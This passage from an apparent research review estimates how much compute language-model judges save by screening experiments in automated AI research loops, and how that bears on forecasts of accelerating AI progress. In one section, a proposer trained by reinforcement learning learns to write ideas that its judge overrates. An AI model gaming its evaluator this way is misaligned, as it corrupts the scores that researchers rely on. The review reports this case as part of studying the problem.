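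Ordinary successive halving also did well. Zhao and colleagues kept the leading half of runs at 20% of training, the leading quarter at 35%, and one run at 50%. On pretraining and fine-tuning, the final loss was on average within 0.007 of the best, about the usual variation between seeds. For ten runs, this schedule uses about 37% of the full budget, compared with 28% for choosing a single run at the 20% mark and finishing it. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping runs early, with a smaller amount from the language model.

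### Wrong rejections and wrong passes

A small trial can pass an idea that fails at full size, as happened with HybridNorm in the 2026 re-test of Transformer modifications. It can also reject an idea that would have worked, such as the combination of modifications that gave the largest gain in the re-test's bigger models.

A small trial can wrongly pass an idea because of luck, a poorly tuned baseline, or a real benefit that shrinks with scale, as some optimizer speedups seem to. This wastes compute, but the next, larger trial usually reveals the mistake. When a small trial wrongly rejects an idea, the mistake normally goes unnoticed because nobody runs the idea again, so early cuts should be lenient.

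For example, a laboratory could keep 54 of the 81 ideas after the first round instead of 27, and a third after each later round. The rounds would have 81, 54, 18, 6 and 2 ideas and use 729 units in total, still a ninth of what running every idea in full would use. If the first trials have a correlation of 0.5 with the final results, the best idea's chance of surviving the first cut rises from about 81% to 97%.

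Lenient cuts and extra seeds help mainly with noise. They help much less when an idea is truly worse in small models but better in large ones, or when it prevents breakdowns that happen only in large runs. Testing at two or three sizes could reveal a method that is behind but narrowing the gap as models grow, although this kind of extrapolation did not improve decisions in DataDecide.

A judge that knows what the idea changes might do better. In the 18 pairs where the trailing run finished ahead, the curves favored the eventual loser, and only the descriptions indicated the winner. A laboratory could therefore ask its judge which trailing ideas have a specific reason to improve with size or longer training, and give those a larger trial.

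## How much compute screening can save

A screen saves compute by raising the share of runs that succeed. The saving depends on the trial success rate p, the share s of good ideas that the screen passes, and the share f of bad ideas that it passes.

### The saving per success

Without a screen, a laboratory needs 1/p runs on average for each success. With one, a fraction ps of all proposed ideas are good and get a run, and a fraction (1 − p)f are bad and get a run anyway. This gives

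runs per success = (ps + (1 − p)f) / (ps).

If judging costs nothing, the number of runs falls by a factor of

saving = s / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This factor has two upper limits. Its denominator, ps + (1 − p)f, is at least ps, so the factor can't exceed 1/p, which a perfect judge would achieve. If s is at least f, the denominator is also at least pf + (1 − p)f = f, so the factor can't exceed s/f either.

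Suppose a judge passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, so that s/f is 4. The last column shows a better judge, which passes only 5% of bad ideas:

| Trial success rate | Runs per success, no screen | Runs per success, with screen | Saving | Saving with a perfect judge | Saving if only 5% of bad ideas pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.75 times | 2.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 10 | 3.25 | 3.1 times | 10 times | 6.4 times |
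| 1% | 100 | 26 | 3.9 times | 100 times | 14 times |

When 43% of ideas work, even a perfect judge can cut compute only by a factor of 2.3, because the ideas that work still have to be run. A lower success rate raises that ceiling, but the judge's accuracy soon limits the saving. When the success rate falls from 10% to 1%, the ceiling rises tenfold, but the first judge's saving rises only from a factor of 3.1 to 3.9. Saving 99% of the compute when 99% of ideas fail would require a judge that almost never passes a bad idea.

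A judge that passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones is roughly as good as the best judge Bansal and colleagues tested, which correctly predicted the direction of 82% of changes. A judge would probably do worse in a real research loop, where no ideas are designed to fail.

The formula also counts all successes equally, so it leaves out the value lost when a screen rejects a rare idea with a very large gain.

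### The cost of judging and of extra ideas

A screen that rejects some good ideas needs more proposals. A laboratory has to generate 1/(ps) ideas per success instead of 1/p, which is a quarter more when s is 80%. Let c be the cost of proposing and judging one idea, as a fraction of a full run. Then

saving = s / (c + ps + (1 − p)f).

This is slightly unfair to the screen, since a loop without one also has to propose its ideas.

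The cost of screening hardly matters for long runs. Wang and colleagues paid about $6.30 for Claude Opus 5 to score 16 candidates, or about 40 cents each, while a typical experiment in their collection cost about $127. Screening at that price adds 0.3% of the cost of a run for each idea, which lowers the saving at a 1% success rate only from 3.9 to 3.8. If screening an idea cost 10% as much as a run, the saving would fall to 2.6. For very short runs, screening can cost more than it saves. At the $3 an hour that Wang and colleagues assume for an H100, a five-minute run on one H100 costs 25 cents, less than scoring one candidate.

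When ideas are easy to generate, a laboratory can make its screen stricter. Suppose the judge scores each idea, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow normal distributions with the same spread. A judge that can pass 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones could then raise its threshold to pass 50% and about 5%. At a success rate of 1%, this would raise the compute saving from a factor of 3.9 to almost 10, but the laboratory would need 200 ideas per success instead of 125. It would also have to rely on the judge's highest scores, which are the hardest to check because they are so few.

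The ideas must also differ from one another. *AIM* derives how many distinct research directions a search must cover to be likely to include a competitive one. If one direction in 20 is competitive, 46 directions are enough for a 90% chance. Screening lets the laboratory run fewer of them, but it still has to think of all 46. If the screen also rejects one competitive direction in five, the laboratory has to think of about 58.

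### How judgment fails late in a research loop

The 43% success rate in the table comes from the system described in *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), in which eight cooperating agents take a recent conference paper, get its code running, and try to beat its main result. The researchers selected 125 papers, leaving out any whose experiment took more than four GPU-hours to repeat. The agents improved on 105 of them, in about five hours each. For each paper, the agents list at least ten ideas and discard any that would change the scoring or the test data. After three changes in a row that only adjust settings, the next must be structural.

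In the logs of these runs that Ji and Ding analysed, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. A perfect judge could therefore have cut compute by a factor of 1.4 early on and 2.3 later. Ji and Ding counted any improvement as a success, and the late gains averaged only 0.3%, so some of the late successes are probably noise. If so, the true late success rate was lower, and a perfect judge could have saved more.

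A real judge would have had trouble exploiting this, because its accuracy fell as the loop went on. Ji and Ding took 366 pairs of changes from 39 of the AutoSOTA tasks. In 296 pairs, one change had worked and the other had not, and both started from the same version of the code. In the rest, both had worked and one had gained more. For each change, three language models read a description, a reason it might help and a plan for implementing it, but not the result. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and Ji and Ding counted its verdict only if the two answers agreed.

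On the 296 pairs, the verdicts were right 79.5% of the time. But across all the pairs, accuracy fell from 82.8% near the start of a run to 56.9% once the loop had made three or more successful changes. The models gave verdicts more often as accuracy fell, on 85% of the late pairs compared with 76% of the early ones.

Ji and Ding's system, Rehearse, restores the lost accuracy by giving the judge a record of similar changes already tried on the same task, each marked as having worked or not. Other ways of presenting the history helped less:

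| What the judge sees | Accuracy on late pairs |
|---|---|
| No history | 56.9% |
| The full history | 70.8% |
| The model's own reflections on past attempts | 74.1% |
| A summary of the history | 80.9% |
| Similar past changes and their outcomes | 83.5% |

The judge needs to read these outcomes, not just avoid ideas that resemble failures. A simple rule that preferred the idea less similar to past failures was right on only 47.8% of the late pairs it decided, though it decided just 23. Good changes are often close to bad ones. In one run, lowering the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 made the model worse, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps improved the model at every step.

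We can estimate savings from these accuracies by again assuming that scores are normally distributed. A late judge without history that passed 80% of good ideas would also pass about 72% of bad ones, and at a 43% success rate it would reduce compute by a factor of only 1.06. If it were given similar past changes, it would pass about 30% of bad ideas and reduce compute by a factor of 1.56. Both savings are somewhat overstated because the accuracies exclude pairs on which the judge gave no verdict. The judge in the first table would need to be right on about 88% of pairs, which is higher than Rehearse's accuracy.

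Past records also helped in tests by Wang and colleagues. Over eight rounds totaling 24 runs, a judge's best gain was 15.8% larger when it had records of 244 earlier experiments. With records from other models, the best gain was 11.6% larger. Collecting the records took about ten times as many experiments as the test itself, so they are worthwhile only for a laboratory that already has them or can reuse them many times.

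### What Rehearse saved in live runs

Ji and Ding then used Rehearse in three live research loops. On nanochat, a small language model that Karpathy released, they compared four versions of the loop. Each ran 100 experiments of 30 minutes, and they repeated every version with five random seeds:

| Version of the loop | Average improvement after 100 experiments |
|---|---|
| Propose one idea and run it | 7.1% |
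| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five and run the judge's favorite | 8.4% |
| Same, with similar past changes shown to the judge | 10.7% |

Proposing more ideas helped only when a judge chose among them. The full system also improved much faster at the start, gaining 8.9% after 30 experiments compared with 3.3% for the ordinary loop. Much of that early lead came from a single change, a smaller batch size, which the full system found sooner because it had more ideas to choose from.

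For the other two loops, the only comparison was between the ordinary version and the full system. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Rehearse matched the ordinary loop's final accuracy after 54 experiments instead of 100, or 46% fewer. On ETTh1, a set of measurements from an electricity transformer, it needed 63 experiments, or 37% fewer. Rehearse finished ahead in nine of the ten pairs of runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but with only five seeds per task, its exact size is uncertain.

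These budgets count only training runs. Ji and Ding leave out the compute used by the judge, which Rehearse calls 20 times before every run to compare each pair of five ideas in both orders. On the photographs, 54 runs with 20 calls each replaced 100 runs, so the system saved compute overall only if a call used less than about 4% of the compute of a run. On ETTh1 the limit was about 3%. For a 30-minute run, either limit is roughly a minute of processor time per call. A short prompt to a small model could easily use less than that, but a long prompt to a leading model might not.

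### Savings in other live loops

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran a larger test at Meta. Their agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine learning tasks, and they repeated every task ten times. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a judge based on the same language model compared them in pairs and picked one to run. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 without the judge to 0.711 with it. The agent with the judge reached 0.684 in 14.9 hours instead of 24, making it about 1.6 times as fast. The judge's computation took about 40 minutes of each 24-hour run, and allowing for that time lowered the final score only to 0.708.

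Some other systems report larger savings:

| System | What the researchers compared | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearse, photographs | Runs needed to match the ordinary loop's final score | 1.9 times |
| Rehearse, ETTh1 | Runs needed to match the ordinary loop's final score | 1.6 times |
| Meta's judge | Hours needed to match the unguided agent's final score | 1.6 times |
| *AIM* | Hours needed to match the strongest rival on one task | 3.1 times |
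| ForeAgent | Running time needed to reach peak performance | 6 times |

The figure for *AIM* is its best result, from a task about speeding up a common language-model operation. Besides ranking ideas, the system checks whether each program carries out its idea and sets how many programs run at once, so ranking explains only part of the gain. Removing the component that groups and ranks ideas lowered the final score on this task from 90.5% to 85.9%.

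ForeAgent's sixfold saving is harder to reconcile with the formula. Zheng and colleagues built this agent around a judge that had picked the better of two programs only 61.5% of the time. The agent writes ten candidates, compares them and runs one. It acts only on the judge's more confident predictions, which are more accurate, but that alone would hardly account for the saving. The comparison also covers just five tasks with three runs each.

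A more likely explanation is that the time needed to reach a given score can exaggerate a small advantage. Suppose an ordinary agent gets most of its gains in two hours and improves only slightly over the next ten. A somewhat better agent could match its final score within two hours and appear six times faster, without cutting the runs needed per success to a sixth. The savings from Rehearse and Meta's judge are measured in a similar way, so they may also overstate the runs saved per success.

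### Why live savings stay below the ceiling

A loop that proposes five ideas and runs one can cut compute by at most a factor of five. Ji and Ding calculate that if 20% of ideas work, their judge's favorite would work 61% of the time, cutting compute about threefold. But they assume that every group of five contains exactly one good idea. If good ideas turn up at random, a third of the groups contain none, and even a perfect judge succeeds only 67% of the time. Averaging Ji and Ding's figures over groups with different numbers of good ideas gives a success rate of about 48% and a 2.4-fold saving. They also assume that the judge's mistakes in different comparisons are unrelated, although a misleading idea would probably win several comparisons in a row.

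Even perfect selection of the best candidate at every step has limited value. Foster and colleagues simulated a perfect judge by running all 15 candidates at each step, keeping the best, and counting only that run toward the agent's compute use. The final score was 0.748, so the real judge's choices had achieved about 42% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. However good the selection, an agent still has to write good candidates, fix its programs and build on earlier results.

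Running an idea doesn't always reveal whether it is good. When Zheng and colleagues compared programs by validation score, the higher-scoring program did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. A loop that selects by validation score can therefore discard a good idea that its judge correctly picked.

The formula also assumes that every run uses the same amount of compute, but bad ideas often crash or make training visibly worse, so their runs can end early. If a failed idea uses a fifth as much compute as a successful one and the success rate is 10%, the judge in the first table would reduce compute by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.1.

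### Combining judgment with small trials

If a judge alone cuts compute by a factor of three and small trials alone cut it by a factor of two, using both would normally cut it by less than a factor of six, because both methods remove many of the same bad ideas.

For example, let 10% of ideas work, and let a small trial cost a tenth of a full run. The judge is free, and both the judge and the trial pass 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones:

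| Screen | Cost per success, in full runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| Small trials only | 4.5 | 2.2 times |
| Judge only | 3.25 | 3.1 times |
| Judge, then small trials, with unrelated mistakes | 2.0 | 5.1 times |
| Judge, then small trials, with identical mistakes | 3.6 | 2.8 times |

Even if their mistakes are unrelated, the judge and the trials together save a factor of 5.1, less than the 6.8 obtained by multiplying their separate savings. This is because the judge has already raised the success rate from 10% to 31%, leaving fewer failures for the trials to catch. If the trials make exactly the same mistakes as the judge, they catch nothing new, and the laboratory does slightly worse than with the judge alone.

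The results from Meta fit this pattern. Foster and colleagues also tested a judge that could run its own small experiments for about five minutes before choosing. This raised its accuracy on pairs of programs from earlier runs from about 65% to 79%. But in the live test, the agent took 15.5 hours to match the unguided score, slightly longer than with judgment alone. The small experiments took time away from full runs, so the agent fell behind at first. It finished with a higher score, 0.729 compared with 0.711, so the extra accuracy was useful in longer runs.

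Small trials are therefore most useful for ideas the judge can't decide about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*. Their system first searches a library of past experiments and runs a small trial only when those records are not enough to decide. They report better research results with fewer calls to the language model.

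A laboratory that already tests ideas at small scale should compare a new judge with that process, not with running every idea in full. In the example above, adding the judge to existing small trials reduces the compute per success from 4.5 full runs to 2.0, a further factor of 2.3, if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the trials. If the mistakes are identical, the further reduction is only a factor of 1.3, all of it from running fewer small trials.

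## Whether the savings grow over time

A screen that cuts compute threefold gives research a one-time speedup unless the judge that picks which ideas to test gets better. The saving could grow from year to year if the judge learns from each experiment. Forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on this kind of growth, but most tests of judges measure only how good they are at one point in time.

### Fixed and learning judges

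Let r be the number of successful ideas a laboratory finds in a year without a screen, and let S be the factor by which a judge raises that number for the same compute. If the judge never changes,

successes per year = S · r,

and the total rises in a straight line. If the judge learns from each experiment, S changes too. A simple version is

change in S per year = g · S · (1 − S/C),

where g sets how quickly the judge improves and C is the largest possible saving, which is 1 divided by the trial success rate. While S is far below C, it grows like compound interest. As it approaches C, the growth stops and the learning judge becomes a fixed one.

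Suppose 10% of ideas work, so C is 10. One laboratory has a fixed judge with a saving of 4. Another has a judge that starts at 2 and learns, with g at 0.5 a year. The totals below count successes in years of work without a screen:

| Time | Fixed judge, saving | Fixed judge, total | Learning judge, saving | Learning judge, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
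| 4 years | 4 | 16 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| 8 years | 4 | 32 | 9.3 | 49.2 |

The laboratory with the learning judge is behind for almost four years and far ahead after eight, but by then its judge has little room to improve. A laboratory that runs 700 experiments a year can't get more than 700 successes a year, however much its judge learns. Further growth has to come from more runs or from ideas with larger gains.

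A single test of a judge measures S. Measuring g requires testing the judge repeatedly as its records build up.

### What past records add

Wang and colleagues use the term "research world model" for a language model that predicts experimental results. The 2,653 records in their October 2026 study came from nine environments, each with its own starting model, data, compute budget and scoring rule. Five involved pretraining small language models that write from left to right. The other four involved pretraining a diffusion language model (which fills in hidden words), teaching a model mathematics, teaching one to program, and speeding up a model's output.

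The judge was Claude Opus 5. The researchers didn't retrain it, but put past records in its prompt and asked it to predict the effects of new changes. Records from the same environment raised the average rank correlation between predictions and results from 0.506 to 0.774:

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
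| Mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Output speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Diffusion pretraining | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The gain was 0.14 with 34 records, 0.27 with 180, and only slightly larger than that with around 500. This pattern fits a judge that learns quickly and then levels off, but it is weak evidence because the tasks differ.

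Records from other environments also helped, but less. For each of the five ordinary pretraining environments, the judge received 244 records from the other four and predicted the effects of 71 changes. The average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. It rose in all five environments, but in two the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

Better predictions led to better choices. When the judge picked three of 16 candidates, records from the same environment cut the average shortfall from the best candidate by 58%, and records from other environments cut it by 52%. These shortfalls were already small. On the 100-million-parameter model, the average fell from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte. The baseline's score had a standard deviation of 0.0054 between seeds, so part of the best candidate's lead was probably luck.

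Past records also helped in the simulated 24-run loop described earlier, where 16 new candidates arrived in each round. Records from the same environment raised the best gain by 15.8%, and records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. These percentages measure the benefit of starting with records, since the judge that started without them also learned from the results of its own choices during the loop. Every change was measured against the same starting model, so successes couldn't build on one another as they would in a real loop. The test therefore shows that records make a judge better, but not that the savings compound.

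Records mattered more than the choice of model. Among 13 language models on the 100-million-parameter task, the best had a correlation of 0.62 without records, and the worst had 0.64 with them. More reasoning raised Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest reasoning level. If this is typical, growth in savings will depend heavily on a laboratory's own logs, which would favour companies that have run many experiments and kept records of the failures.

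Newer models seem to have better research judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked various Claude models what to do next. Another Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The comparison between models is the better evidence, since they all faced the same moments. The win rates don't show that the models have better judgment than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could be improved.

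### New records can be needed just to stand still

A judge can also help train the model that proposes ideas. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, did this with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every proposal. They estimate that running 25,600 proposals on a model with 486 million parameters would cost over $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results from 100 real records and used its predictions as the scores. At three points in training, they ran some of the proposals GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its records, for a total of 200 real runs.

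On new tasks with left-to-right language models, proposals from the trained proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals lowered it by 0.006, even with 300 records in the prompt. Collecting those records cost about $60,000, while the trained proposer cost $56,100 including its training.

The average gain rose little after the second update to the judge's records. It was 0.002 before the first update, 0.011 after it, and 0.018, 0.017 and 0.019 after the next three. On diffusion models, the best proposals improved with each of the three updates.

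The judge did not become more accurate during training. With updated records, it picked the better of two proposals 61% to 69% of the time throughout. When the researchers left its original 100 records unchanged, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to write ideas that the judge overrated. The proposer changed in both cases, so Lin and colleagues also had the judge score the same proposals from late in training with each set of records. It was right 46% of the time with the old records and 61% with the new ones.

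In the growth equation, this looks like a judge with g close to zero, despite a steady supply of new results. The later proposals may have been harder to tell apart, in which case the judge could have learned something even though its accuracy stayed steady. Even so, much of the new information served to keep accuracy from falling.

One mistaken prediction shows how the decline happens. The judge predicted that changing how much text the small model NanoChat processes before each update would help, but the change usually made the model worse. With the old records, this idea's share of the NanoChat proposals grew from 30% to 79%. In the other version, the researchers ran seven examples of the idea, five of which made the model worse, and its share fell to 8%.

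Running the proposals the judge picked also led to a higher average gain than running random ones, 0.017 compared with 0.011. A laboratory would still need to run some of the rejected ideas.

### Why the growth may stop

Past results can mislead when the baseline changes. Wang and colleagues tested a simple method that predicts the effect of a change from the most similar past changes. For one variant of the Muon optimizer on NanoChat, it predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had mostly helped other models, but the variant caused a loss of 0.036. NanoChat's baseline already used Muon, so it already had the usual benefit of switching to it. Claude Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035 without any records of past changes.

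A language model can therefore take a different baseline into account when a simpler method can't. But a laboratory's own baseline also changes over time. Once the laboratory adopts Muon, its records of how much Muon helped are a poor guide to the next optimizer change. *You can't skip exploration* argues that taste goes out of date, and this is one way it happens, since each success makes some old records less useful. Both October studies measured every change from a fixed baseline, so neither tested how quickly old records become less useful.

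Useful changes also become rarer as a system improves, as the AutoSOTA logs showed. NanoChat was already well tuned, and none of the methods that Lin and colleagues compared improved it much. Even the best of four proposals gained at most 0.0012 bits per byte on average, less than twice the variation between seeds. The maximum possible savings rise as the success rate falls, so a judge could save a laboratory a growing share of its compute while the laboratory's progress slows.

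More records may not help when they contain opinions instead of measured results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked language models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Examples of past preferences helped some models but not others, and models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

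### How forecasts treat research taste

In *AI 2027*, better experiment selection keeps progress accelerating after AI has automated coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI researchers as good as the best human researchers, but 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, would make AI research 25 times as fast. The extra speed gives only a factor of seven, because the compute for experiments doesn't grow with it. The larger number gives a factor of three, and raising everyone to the level of the best gives 2.5. A discount for lack of diversity brings the product down to about 25. For later systems, whose research taste is far beyond any person's, they assume factors of 250 and 2,000.

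The factor of seven comes from a guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would still progress at 40% of their usual speed. If progress came only from experiments, and all experiments were equally valuable, they would progress at 10%. The guess implies that people can already tell fairly well which experiments to keep, or that much of their work needs little compute. If people already screen well, an AI judge has less to add at first.

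The same group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes growth in taste explicit. Let A be the efficiency of a company's software, X its capacity to run experiments, and T its research taste. In simplified form,

growth rate of A = T · X / A^β,

where β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Taste improves as AI does. If training compute is fixed, T is proportional to A^m, and

growth rate of A ∝ X · A^(m − β).

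When m is larger than β, progress accelerates without more compute. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* calls this a "tastularity" and argues that the limits of taste are probably far away, since tiny differences between people already produce huge differences in taste.

In the later model's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling of taste takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(β/m − 1)). In *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The forecasters attribute most of that difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. They remain very uncertain, and 17% of their simulations are at least as fast as *AI 2027*.

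These are the main numbers and the evidence closest to each:

| Forecast | Assumption about taste | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Choosing experiments as well as the best employee, not the median one, makes research 3.25 times as fast | A survey of eight people |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI could become at least 1,000 times better than the best people | No direct measurement; most live screens saved a factor of 1.6 to 3 compared with no screen |
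| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Taste improves by 19% with each doubling of effective compute | Newer models judge better, but nobody has measured the rate |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If taste improves 19% with each doubling of effective compute, a thousandfold improvement would take more than a trillionfold increase in effective compute. The 19% figure is itself extrapolated from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills.

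Tests of screening also can't show whether the thousandfold figure is right. Even if only 1% of ideas work, perfect screening saves a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 10 would have to come from thinking of better ideas, which Kokotajlo and Lifland include in selection, or from recognizing rare ideas with enormous gains.

Other forecasts give more weight to limits on compute and time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the required research effort is growing, which would make progress accelerate. The two main obstacles it identifies are that a fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new generation of AI may take months to train. A better judge would ease the shortage of compute but do little to shorten a training run.

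Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a forecast must account for how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort in parallel. This matters for a learning judge too. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments at once gets 1,000 new records, but none of those results can help it choose among the 1,000. Running them in ten batches would let the judge learn nine times between batches, but the laboratory would have to wait for each batch to finish.
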